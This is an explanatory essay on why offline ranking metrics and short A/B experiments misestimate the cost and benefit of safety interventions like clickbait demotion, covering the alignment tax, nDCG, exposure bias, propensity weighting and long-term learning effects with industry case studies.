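# How offline metrics and short experiments misstate the cost and benefit of safety interventions

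## What a safety intervention costs and where the cost is measured

Recommender systems choose and order what people see on social feeds, video sites and shopping pages. A safety intervention is a change to a recommender system or chatbot that is meant to reduce harm, such as ranking misleading headlines lower, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or making it flatter people less. It usually has a cost, which may be fewer clicks, fewer customers, or fewer useful answers. Before keeping the change, developers mostly estimate this cost from a score computed on stored data or a live test that runs for a week or two. Either estimate can be badly wrong, sometimes even about whether there is a cost.

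Facebook and Google have both announced measures against clickbait without giving a figure for the cost. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes Facebook's method. The company labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait by asking whether they withheld information needed to understand the article (as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet") and whether they exaggerated it misleadingly. Software then identified phrases that were common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook lowered links in the feed if they came from pages or websites that kept posting such headlines, and a page that stopped would escape the penalty. Facebook said it was responding to users who wanted less clickbait. Google (2026) gave a similar reason for a February 2026 change to Discover, its feed of articles, which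 reduces clickbait among other things. Google said that people in its tests found the feed "more useful and worthwhile".

Removing clickbait from a feed probably reduces clicks at first, because people do click on it. The effect a year later is harder to predict, since people who waste less time on bad links might open the app more often. Facebook tested this by keeping a random group of users on a version of the feed with fewer quality filters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that switching off the filters against clickbait and ad farms had the biggest impact. After one month, the users without the filters were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them). After two years they were less active, so an experiment that ended at one month would have missed the filters'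 long-term benefit to activity.

### The alignment tax

In AI safety, the alignment tax is the usual name for what a developer loses in usefulness, money or time by making a system safer, compared with leaving it unchanged. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want from it. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano wanted a name for the gap between an AI that reliably tries to do what its owner wants and one that is simply competent, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

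Yudkowsky's version was about added development time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of his writing, proposes that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer if that is less. The argument relies on examples from ordinary engineering. NASA has paid a hundred times as much per line for almost bug-free code as for ordinary code, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into preventing it from exploding.

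In *Alignment Tax*, markovial warns that the word "tax" can suggest money when the loss is something else. The article also describes a scale from no tax, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all of its performance. The scale should also include negative values, because a safer system is sometimes also the better product.

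*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on the OpenAI models discussed below, describes three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a loss in what the system can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and paid human feedback that the work requires. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess is 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Offline scores and live tests are relevant only to the performance tax, so "alignment tax" refers to that tax from here on.

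For language models, the tax is commonly measured as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after it. Leike prefers to express the loss as extra computing. If the safer model needs T% more computing per answer to get back to the old score, the tax is T%, so a model that must write two answers every time and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (Leike gives 40% for a model that must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the same rule gives 30%, since only three of the four are extra.) Leike's measure is attractive because extra computing has a price, unlike a benchmark point.

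Benchmarks miss some of the tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and two rivals with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, spread more widely. Leike counts the restrictions as a performance tax, while noting that the products differed in other ways. Benchmarks can also miss gains. In OpenAI's human comparisons, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. That is a large negative tax, although the comparison doesn't measure what people lose when a model refuses a legitimate request.

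### Four places to look for it

The easiest way to test a safety intervention is on stored data. For example, without showing users anything new, a developer can take last month's log of what people saw and clicked, reorder the items with the new ranking, and check how high the clicked items land. The result is an offline metric, as is a chatbot's score on a fixed set of test questions.

A live experiment, or A/B test, costs more. The company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares what they do. If users chose for themselves, those who picked a cleaner feed would probably differ from those who didn't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start except for chance differences, which are very small on average with millions of users. The company wants to measure the treatment effect, which for one person is the difference between what they would do with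 the change and without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time, so the test estimates an average effect by subtracting one group's mean from the other's.

These tests typically last from three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The paper cites an earlier survey of 13 organisations, which found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Everyone at the workshop agreed that companies care most about outcomes over quarters or years, and that running experiments long enough to observe them would be infeasible. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, so the most common practice is to run a short test and extrapolate.

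The third place where the cost is measured is a comparison that runs for months or years. Companies sometimes run one, often by withholding a change from a random group after everyone else has received it (a holdout).

The fourth is the whole population after launch. According to *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026), most industrial A/B tests are meant to estimate the difference between everyone having the change and nobody having it. But after a full launch, there is no comparison group left, so the company has to infer that difference from other evidence.

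Companies mostly compare engagement or retention in these places. Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, commenting or spending time watching. Retention measures whether people choose to use the platform at all, for example by counting daily or monthly users. They say teams typically decide whether to launch a feature based on one or two weeks of clicks, impressions and quality scores, and look at daily active users later, when they compare six to twelve months of their work with a holdout.

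### Whose cost

Even when all of these numbers are right, they may not show who is better or worse off. A single change can lose the developer money while helping the user, or leave both worse off while protecting a stranger, so an evaluation should record the effects on the developer, the user and everyone else separately.

Retention benefits the developer, because people who return see more advertising or keep paying a subscription. It is also some indirect evidence that users benefit, since a person who got nothing from a product would presumably drift away. In *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, Rijo (2026) reports an interview in which Jeff Horwitz, a journalist who has covered Meta for years, cited an internal memo to the effect that its users distrusted the company but kept logging in. This is only limited evidence that retention can mislead, since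 people can distrust a company and still get a lot out of its product. People may also stay because everyone else does, in which case high retention is a sign that they are trapped. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) discusses this kind of trap, in which a teenager who quits while friends remain risks being left out, and might be better off if they all quit together.

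Platforms also survey users directly, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that these changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which takes a very large sample to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. This could mean that the change didn't benefit people, or that the question was too coarse to detect a benefit. I suspect retention so often stands in for user benefit because ranking changes shift it enough to measure.

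Finally, safety interventions affect people who don't use the product, or don't use it as readers. Publishers lose traffic when a feed demotes them. Felton argues that mass use of social media can affect even teenagers who abstain, because it changes the social life around them. With chatbots, the people who benefit are more clearly separate from those who are inconvenienced. When a model refuses to help with a dangerous request, the people it protects may never have opened the app, while mistaken refusals annoy customers. An A/B test that compares customers with other customers will measure that annoyance but not the protection of people outside the app.

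### Three errors in an estimate

Within a single ledger, the error in an offline estimate of the tax splits into three parts:

*true tax − offline estimate = (short-run effect − offline estimate) + (long-run effect − short-run effect) + (population effect − long-run effect)*

The short-run and long-run effects are what a short and a long experiment would measure among their participants. The population effect, which is the true tax, is the eventual loss once everyone has the change. Every quantity is expressed as a loss, so a gain is negative. The equation holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel, but quite different evidence is relevant to each bracket.

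In an invented example, stored data suggest that demoting clickbait will reduce daily users by 2%. A two-week test finds a loss of 0.5%, a two-year experiment finds a gain of 0.3%, and the effect on the whole population is a gain of 0.6%. The brackets are then −1.5, −0.8 and −0.3 percentage points, so the offline estimate overstated the loss by 2.6 percentage points. With other numbers, the brackets could cancel out and the offline estimate would be right by luck.

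Every term in the sum must have the same unit, so offline scores have to be converted into changes in daily users. A common offline score for rankings is nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top of the list. If the new ranking lowers nDCG by 0.02, and past launches suggest that each 0.01 drop goes with a 1% loss of daily users, the offline estimate is the 2% loss used above. If the true rate were half as large, the estimate would be 1% and the first bracket would shrink from −1.5 to −0.5, even though the feed had not changed. The rate also depends on which outcome is being predicted. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) tested this on OTTO, a shopping platform, and found that one offline score predicted how often a click led to a purchase, while the product of that score and a second one was a strong proxy for units sold.

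The first bracket remains even after a perfect conversion, because a log records how people reacted to what the old system showed them, and the new one will show them something else. The second bracket exists because people adapt as they form habits, tire of novelties, or learn whether a feed is worth opening. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, but they named a few exceptions. One was changes to content quality signals, a group that includes clickbait filters. The rarity of sign changes is therefore least reassuring for a common type of safety intervention.

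The third bracket covers what happens when everybody has the new version. Users in the two arms of a test see each other's posts, and *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulates how this affects results on networks of up to a billion people. In the main model, each person posts a base amount, plus an extra amount if they have the new version, plus a response to what their friends posted the day before. During a test, treated users have many untreated friends, so they respond to fewer extra posts than they would after a launch. Untreated users also respond to their treated friends' extra posts, and subtracting the comparison group's posting from the treated group's removes that increase from the estimate.

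On networks where people have similar numbers of friends, the test measures about 1 − νρ of the launch effect. Here ν is the strength of the response to each post seen, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of friendships, which on such networks is close to the average number of friends. The test measures half of the effect when νρ is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. Running the test longer doesn't help, because the measured difference settles within days while the full effect is still spreading. If a safety change made people post less, a test in this model would understate the cost. The size of the error on a real platform depends on the value of νρ there, which someone would have to measure.

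Results also depend on who is in the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests can over-represent heavy users and miss anyone inactive that week, and that people who join later may differ from both groups.

Estimates of an intervention's benefit have the same three errors. For clickbait, the offline estimate might be the number of headlines labelled as clickbait that remain near the top of a reordered feed, and a short test might count complaints. Neither measures how publishers respond. While a test covers a small share of users, publishers have little reason to write differently, and the test and control groups draw on the same supply of headlines. After a launch, publishers do have a reason to change. If they switch to plainer headlines, the test understated the benefit, and if they find phrases that the filter doesn't detect, the test overstated it. Before the 2016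 change, Facebook had already demoted links that people clicked and then quickly left, but Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that pages were still relying on clickbait.

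## Offline ranking metrics and how well they predict live results

To score a new ranking offline, a developer needs a log of what people saw and did, a rule for splitting the log, a label for each item, and a formula for calculating the score. In 2025 ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, used this method to compare three recommendation models for its video platform. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

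ARD gave the models up to 500 recent actions per user from the previous 90 days. It split the data by time, so the models learned from the earlier 80% and predicted the actions in the remaining 20%. With a random split, a model can learn from what someone did on Thursday and then be tested on what they did on Wednesday. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, complain that researchers still widely use random splits. They add that different software packages can give the same algorithm significantly different scores even with matching settings, and that arbitrary choices like these sometimes affect scores more than the improvement a paper reports. Such choices could also account for a 1% or 2% drop after a safety change.

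The label is usually 1 if the person clicked, watched or bought the item in the held-out part of the log, and 0 if not. Search companies sometimes pay people to judge relevance, but recommender systems seldom have such judgements, so they use people's actions as a proxy for their opinions.

Finally, the formula turns labels and positions into a score. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the labels and gives less credit to items further down:

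*DCG = y₁/log₂2 + y₂/log₂3 + y₃/log₂4 + …*

Here y₁ is the label of the first item, y₂ the label of the second, and so on. A relevant item is worth 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. Evaluators usually stop counting at some position, often the tenth. If the labels have several grades, some evaluators replace y with 2^y − 1 so that the best items count for much more. This substitution makes no difference when labels are only 0 or 1.

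Normalised DCG, or nDCG, divides this sum by the highest DCG that any ordering of the same items could reach. The developer then averages the result over many users or searches.

### The story nobody saw

Suppose a feed showed a clickbait story, A, first and an ordinary story, C, second, with a third story, B, too low for anyone to see. People clicked on A and C. The developer uses the click log to score two rankings. The first is A, C, B. The second is a safer order, C, B, A, which puts the clickbait last.

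A and C are labeled 1, and B is labeled 0. The order A, C, B has a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, the highest possible, so its nDCG is 1. The safer order has a DCG of 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an nDCG of 1.5/1.63 = 0.92, so it appears 8% worse.

But the zero for B is only a guess. Nobody turned B down, because nobody had the chance. The same log gives quite different answers if the developer treats the labels differently:

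| Treatment of the labels | nDCG of A, C, B | nDCG of C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| B counts as 0 because nobody clicked it | 1 | 0.92 |
| Half of viewers would have clicked B | 1 | 0.97 |
| All viewers would have clicked B | 1 | 1 |
| The score leaves out unseen items | 1 | 1 |
| The click on A doesn't count, and B counts as 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

If everyone would have clicked B, the safer ranking scored 8% lower only because B had no label. Leaving unseen items out of the score also removes the gap, but it can hide a real loss, since B might be dull. In the last row, the developer gives no value to a click on a misleading headline, and the safer ranking scores much higher than the other.

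Exposure bias arises because a log contains reactions only to what the old system showed people. It usually inflates the apparent cost of demoting an item, because that item got some of its clicks from having the best position, while the items that replace it had little chance to get any. Said and colleagues write that an offline test rewards a model for finding what the user somehow found in the past, though the user might have been happier with something else.

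### Evidence that offline scores work

Despite this problem, offline scores can be very good at picking the better of two rankings. The strongest evidence comes from Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested 114 pairs of ranking models on real shoppers and measured how many units they bought. It used interleaving, which merges the results of both models into one list for the same shopper and needs far less traffic than an A/B test. For the offline comparison, the researchers replayed about two million real searches shortly after shoppers made them and computed 36 variants of the offline score.

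nDCG over the top ten results, with actual purchases as labels, correctly predicted the live winner in 94% of the 114 pairs. Among the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference, it was right 97% of the time (95% confidence interval 92 to 99%). These percentages imply that it was right on about 9 of the other 13 pairs. Thirteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but close results are presumably harder to predict.

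The researchers also tried labeling each product with the probability that a shopper buys it after seeing it. They divided the product's purchases for a search by the number of times shoppers had seen it in that search's results, and corrected for position. Agreement with the live winner fell to 62–75% across all pairs, depending on the variant, and 66–78% across the significant ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

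This is surprising, because the correction was meant to remove a bias. The probabilities may be noisy for products that shoppers rarely saw. Raw purchases could also favour whichever model is closer to the one shoppers were using at the time. If that model also tended to win the live comparisons, raw purchases would seem accurate because of the bias. The agreement rates don't show which explanation is right.

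Changing the formula mattered much less than changing the label. A score that weighted the top ten positions equally also reached 97% on the significant pairs when it used purchases. Statistical precision was no guide to accuracy either. In offline comparisons of all 6,328 pairs of the 113 models, nDCG with purchase probabilities found slightly more significant differences than nDCG with purchases, though at best both found them in over 99% of pairs. With two million searches, almost any difference is significant, including differences in the wrong direction.

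It is also easier to identify the better system than to estimate how much better it is, and developers need to know the size of an alignment tax. The shopping platform OTTO tried to measure the relationship between offline metrics and live results directly. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* describes a neural network that takes the relative importance of clicks and orders as an extra input, so the company can change that weighting without training a new model. OTTO randomly divided its users into five groups, gave each group a different weighting for two weeks in 2024, and recorded about 5.3 million impressions per group.

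The offline score for clicks was the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20. Each 1% rise in this score went with a 0.9% rise in the live click rate (interval 0.87 to 0.93%). The offline score for orders was the share of those clicked items that the customer also ordered. Each 1% rise in this score raised the live purchase rate after a click by an estimated 1.3%, but the interval was wide (0.3 to 2.2%) because purchases are rare. A 1% rise in the click score also reduced the purchase rate after a click by about 0.2%, though total sales still rose.

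A developer could use the same method for a safety intervention by testing a clickbait penalty at several strengths. This would measure how much the live outcome changes with the offline score, rather than relying on an estimate from unrelated past launches. The result would be reliable only for that kind of change, though. OTTO's five groups are five settings of one model, and the relationship between offline and live results might be different for a clickbait penalty than for a shift between clicks and orders.

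*Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) describes charts in which Airbnb's nDCG and live booking gains both improve over successive models. But the charts leave out the failed attempts, which outnumbered the successes, so they can't show how often nDCG improved without raising bookings. Even the first neural network that Airbnb put into use was neutral on bookings.

Simulation avoids that selection problem. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six artificial environments, most with 1,000 simulated users and 1,700 items. They tuned each recommender on stored ratings and computed its offline scores, then let it choose items step by step while it learned from the new ratings. Better offline scores went with higher average ratings in all six environments. In the environment they examined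 most closely, a higher nDCG came with little improvement in ratings beyond a certain point.

If real platforms are on the flat part of that curve, as Krauth and colleagues think they may be, a safety change could lower nDCG slightly with almost no loss to users. The simulations favored offline scores, however, because the researchers drew the stored ratings at random from all combinations of user and item, which removes exposure bias. Real logs have that bias because the system that produced them chose what to show.

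### Offline winners that lost

In ARD's offline comparison, a neural network scored highest, with an nDCG of 0.099 over the top ten recommendations. A matrix factorisation model, which summarises users and items as short lists of numbers, scored 0.095. A much simpler method, which recommends programmes similar to those a person has already watched, scored lowest at 0.094.

ARD then tested all three for two weeks on 109,318 registered users. It gave each model 30% of the traffic and split the rest between an editors' list and random picks. The results reversed the offline order: users given the simple method's recommendations watched 49.7% of a programme on average, against 45.3% for matrix factorisation and 44.7% for the neural network. The simple method also had the highest click rate, at 3.87% against 3.60% for both of the others, but that difference was not statistically significant. All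 three had much higher click rates than the editors' list (1.20%) and the random picks (0.95%).

So the offline test was wrong about a fairly small difference between good models. The test still had some use, since its error gives ARD no reason to recommend programmes at random. But a developer estimating an alignment tax usually has to judge small differences between good systems.

Although its lists were slightly less varied, the simple method also recommended more of the catalogue than the other two models and relied less on the most popular programmes, both of which ARD values as a public broadcaster. If ARD had chosen it for those reasons on the offline evidence alone, it would have expected nDCG to be about 5% lower, but people watched more in the live test.

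Part of the mismatch may come from how ARD filtered the model's recommendations before showing them. In the live test, it removed programmes that a person had already watched and news older than 48 hours, and for a series it recommended only the first episode of the first season. If the offline test gave a model credit for predicting that someone would watch episode six, such predictions could not improve its results in the live test.

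Booking.com, the travel site, found no clear relationship between higher offline scores and better business results. Data Science Central's *Surprise* summarises the company's review of 23 ranking and classification models. The company measured conversion, the rate at which visitors make a booking, in randomised trials. Across 46 comparisons, the correlation between the change in a model's offline score and the change in conversion was −0.1. With so few comparisons, this is hard to distinguish from zero or a weak positive correlation, so it isn't evidence that better models hurt the business.

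This contradicts Amazon's 97% less directly than it seems to. Wang and colleagues tested whether the offline winner also won live, while Booking.com tested whether larger offline gains brought larger business gains. A score could usually pick the live winner even if larger gains in that score didn't bring larger business gains. Booking.com also combined many kinds of model with different offline scores, while all of Amazon's comparisons were about product search.

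*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2019) offers several explanations for the weak relationship between offline metrics and live results. A mature product may have little left to gain. An improved model may agree with the old one in most cases, so few users see any difference. Very accurate predictions can unsettle people. A model may also get better at producing clicks that don't lead to bookings. In one case, a model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a person was looking at. People clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many similar options hurt bookings.

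Page speed also affects live results, but offline ranking scores don't measure it. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. A safety filter that has to check every item before the page loads could lower conversion in the same way.

In a more recent case, new models for predicting conversions in Pinterest's advertising system cut offline error by 20 to 45%, according to the company's February 2026 account, quoted in Sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*. In the live test, the cost per action for advertisers in key segments was unchanged or slightly worse. Sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) attributes this partly to a mismatch in the live system, where different parts used different versions of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users and items. The mismatch had a fairly small effect on simpler models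 but noticeably reduced the accuracy of a more complex design. Pinterest's engineers write in *Bridging the Gap* that they have since built the lessons into their launch process.

Problems like these could affect estimates of a safety intervention's benefit as well as its cost. For example, every story in last month's log might have a clickbait score, because the classifier has had time to process them all. In a live feed, the newest stories might not have a score yet, so they would get past the filter.

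*A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* (Beel, Genzmehr and colleagues, 2013) found that offline and live results often contradicted each other for systems that recommend research papers. The results can also disagree when the same people take part in both evaluations, so differences between offline and live users can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Why a safety change is a hard case

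Amazon's offline score and live test both measured purchases. ARD's offline score measured which programmes people chose, while the clearest live difference was in how much of a programme they watched. Pinterest improved its predictions of conversions, then judged the result by what advertisers paid. The offline score predicted live results best at Amazon, where the two measures matched most closely.

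A clickbait filter is designed to break this match, because a click on a misleading headline is a poor sign of value to the reader. A developer who scores the filter on clicks is treating those clicks as a good sign of value. Losing them may still hurt the company.

Offline metrics also predict live results better when the old and new systems rank similar candidates. Large recommender systems usually work in two stages: a fast stage picks a set of candidates from the whole catalogue, and a slower stage puts them in order. When a developer changes only the order, people may have seen most of the items before, so the log has some data on them. A safety intervention often removes candidates altogether. Other items replace them, and the less the old system showed those items, the less the developer knows about them.

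Safety interventions can also have only small effects on total activity, as Facebook's quality filters did in a long test. An offline score that reliably separates a good ranking from a poor one may not detect a difference of a fraction of a percent.

None of these comparisons reports safety interventions separately, so we can't use them to estimate how often offline scores are wrong about one. Given the conditions, the error rate is probably higher than for ordinary changes to a search engine. The likely direction of the error depends on the change. Offline scores will tend to overstate the harm from a filter that promotes neglected items, but they could understate it for a filter that slows the page or often acts by mistake on new posts.

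### Reweighting the log

A developer can repair some of the exposure bias by giving more weight to clicks on items that few people had a chance to see. This is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that a visitor saw the item under the old ranking. For N visits, the estimate is:

*expected clicks per visit = (1/N) × the sum, over all logged clicks, of (chance of seeing the item under the new ranking ÷ chance of seeing it under the old ranking)*

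Suppose that everyone sees the first story in a feed, half of visitors see the second, and one in ten sees the third. This time, then, a few people did reach story B. The old ranking was A, C, B, and the log covers 1,000 visits:

| Story | Clicks in the log | Chance of seeing it, old | Chance of seeing it, new | Weight | Estimated clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clickbait) | 500 | 100% | 10% | 0.1 | 50 |
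| C | 200 | 50% | 100% | 2 | 400 |
| B | 30 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 150 |
| Total | 730 | | | | 600 |

The safer ranking would lose 130 of 730 clicks, or about 18%. If the developer had used each story's raw click rate to measure its appeal, the estimated loss would have been 56%, because raw click rates greatly understate the appeal of B and C. Only 3% of all visitors clicked on B, but reweighting shows that 30% of those who saw it did. The safer ranking still loses clicks in this example, but about two thirds of the apparent loss was due to the stories' positions.

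Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, show that DCG with such weights gives the right answer on average if five conditions hold:

- What a person sees in one visit doesn't affect what they do in another.
- Whether they see an item depends only on its position.
- The appeal of an item doesn't depend on the other items around it.
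- A click requires that the person sees the item and that the item appeals to them.
- Every item that the new ranking could show had some chance of reaching people under the old one.

The usual logarithmic formula also assumes that attention falls off as 1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on down the list. A platform can instead measure how far people scroll and use the real figures.

Jeunen and colleagues argue against the normalised version. In a simple variant of their example, a feed has one slot and two visitors. The first visitor gets a value of 1 from story A and 0 from story B. The second gets 1 from A and 2.5 from B. Always showing B is the better choice, because it gives an average value of 1.25, compared with 1 for A. Normalising divides each visitor's result by the best that visitor could have had. A then scores 1 and 0.4, an average of 0.7, while B scores 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, so A wrongly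 ranks above B.

In an experiment with 192 models trained on a public dataset of film ratings, nDCG reversed the order that DCG gave for about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs. The two metrics order models the same way if every user has the same number of relevant items with equal labels, but on a real platform some people like two things in a session and others like fifty. Plain DCG is therefore a better basis for estimating the cost of an intervention, and with the right weights it is also expressed in useful units, such as likes per session.

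The researchers then tested the weighted score on a short-video platform, using about a week of data from a live experiment with more than 40 million users. On the main feed, the daily offline estimate of likes and similar actions closely followed the live figure, with correlations of 0.98 for the old ranking and 0.91 for the new one. The correlations for nDCG were −0.91 and −0.80. Each correlation covers only a handful of days, so the exact values don't mean much, and following one system from day to day is a different task from comparing two systems.

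Every version of DCG and nDCG correctly scored the new system higher in all 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons covered four kinds of user action on five days of the same experiment, and the researchers had chosen a setting in which the new system was clearly better. A metric that always scored the new system higher, whatever the data, would have had the same result.

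Inverse propensity weighting fails for items that nobody could have seen. If B had no chance of reaching a visitor, it has no clicks to reweight, and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The sum leaves B out, so the safer ranking looks worse than it is. Said and colleagues regard this as the core problem of offline evaluation, because the items a better recommender would find are often ones the old recommender never showed.

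Items that almost nobody saw are nearly as difficult. Suppose only one visitor in 1,000 reached B, and 30% of those who saw it would click. B's weight in the new ranking is then 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. About three logs out of four will contain no clicks on B, so the estimate for B will be zero. Most of the others will contain one click, which counts as 500. The true figure is 150, which the method would give on average over many logs, but the developer has only one log.

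The usual remedy is to clip the weights. Jeunen and colleagues cap one divided by the old chance, using a maximum of 200 for part of their data. In the example, that cap reduces the weight of a click on B from 500 to 100, and the average estimate from 150 clicks to 30. Clipping makes the estimate vary less, but it also makes it too low on average for items that the old system rarely showed. If a safety change promotes those items, the clipped estimate overstates how many clicks the change would lose.

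Better data would help more than a better formula. A platform could occasionally show neglected items at random, so that each has a known chance of being seen. This is difficult with a catalogue of millions, but the developer only needs data on items that the new ranking would show, so testing a clickbait filter wouldn't require showing people more clickbait. Another option, which Said and colleagues mention, is to ask users or experts about items directly, though they expect this to be hard on a large scale.

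Even complete data about past exposure can't show how people will behave once they have gotten used to a new ranking. Reweighting assumes that people who are shown an article tomorrow will react as similar people did in the log. But someone who has learned to distrust headlines may ignore an article today, yet click on it after a month of seeing fewer misleading ones.

In simulations by Krauth and colleagues, a recommender that offered everyone the items with the highest average rating had nearly the same nDCG as one that chose at random, yet users ended up rating the first one's choices much higher. The simulated users grew to like topics more after seeing them repeatedly, and by the end their average liking for two of the topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers kept tastes fixed, the highest-rated items did no better than random ones.

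## How effects change after a short experiment ends

A live experiment avoids the main weakness of stored data, because people react to the new version itself. But it records their reactions only while it runs, usually for a week or two. Later, people get bored with new features, learn what to ignore, trust the product more or less than they did, and sometimes leave. Any of these changes can make the effect of a safety intervention grow, shrink or change sign.

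### Novelty and false trends

People often try a feature because it is new. If a third of a video app's users press a new button in its first week and most of them never press it again, a one-week test will greatly overstate how useful the button is. A short test can also understate the value of a redesign, because people are slow with it until they learn where everything is.

Pinterest tested badging for more than a year. A badge is usually a small number on an app's icon that shows something is waiting for the user. Sigerson and colleagues report that badging raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. A company that relied on the first figure would have expected almost three times the lasting benefit. It would also have overestimated how many daily users it would lose by removing badges to spare people the constant prompts.

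Most experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how much these effects matter. One platform ignores the first few days of data because of novelty effects, while some participants thought they wouldn't usually change a decision.

Some early trends are only chance. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a Microsoft test in which the average effect on an important metric since the start of the test was negative but rose for four days. Extending the trend suggested that the effect would be positive by the sixth day, as if people were starting to like the feature. They warn that such trends are often to be expected.

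Suppose a change has no effect, but by chance the treated group is 1% lower than the other group on the first day and level with it from then on. The running average of the daily difference over the first four days will be −1%, −0.5%, −0.33% and −0.25%. It rises every day even though the groups have been level since the second. A safety team that hopes an early loss will turn into a gain can easily mistake this rise for evidence that it will.

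### Learning to ignore ads

People also learn over weeks or months what deserves their attention. As an invented example, suppose a search page shows more ads and gets 6% more clicks on them. If the extra ads are poor, people may slowly become 8% less likely to click on any ad they see. Total ad clicks would then fall to 1.06 × 0.92, or about 97.5% of the old level, turning the 6% gain into a 2.5% loss. Google found this kind of learning on its search page. Its researchers call it ads blindness, and the reverse, when good ads make people more willing to click, ads sightedness.

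Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running a longer test wasn't enough. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect of the change, and the immediate effect varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

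One design ends with a period in which both groups get the same version. If people who have spent three months with extra ads still click less than the others when everyone sees the same page, their earlier experience must be the reason. But the company can't measure this effect until the three months are over.

The other design gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google took a new random sample of users, identified by browser cookie, from a large pool that normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day. It compared them with a fixed group that had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, but only the fixed group had had time to learn from it, so if that group clicked 3% less, the learned effect so far was −3%.

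Google used this method on ten changes to the number of ads or to the way it ranked them. People became more or less willing to click depending on the average quality of the ads they had been seeing. In each case their willingness approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. We can write such a curve as:

*learned effect after t days = final learned effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))*

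Here h is the half-life, the number of days needed to close half of the remaining gap. A shared half-life lets a company estimate the final effect before it arrives. If h is 30 days, for example, people will show three quarters of the final effect after 60 days. But the same half-life may not apply to other kinds of change. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model, and on mobile phones the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

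The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this benefited both users and the business. In a short test, a cut like that can look like a pure loss of revenue. The paper also reports that the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages behind them drove the learning. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking.

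People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, but the researchers make a seemingly good argument that the measured learning isn't just a quirk of this sample. Ad quality reliably predicted the learned effects, and it is hard to see why it would predict such a quirk. However, the method measures only the average for a whole group, so it can't separate people changing their habits from a change in who remains in the group.

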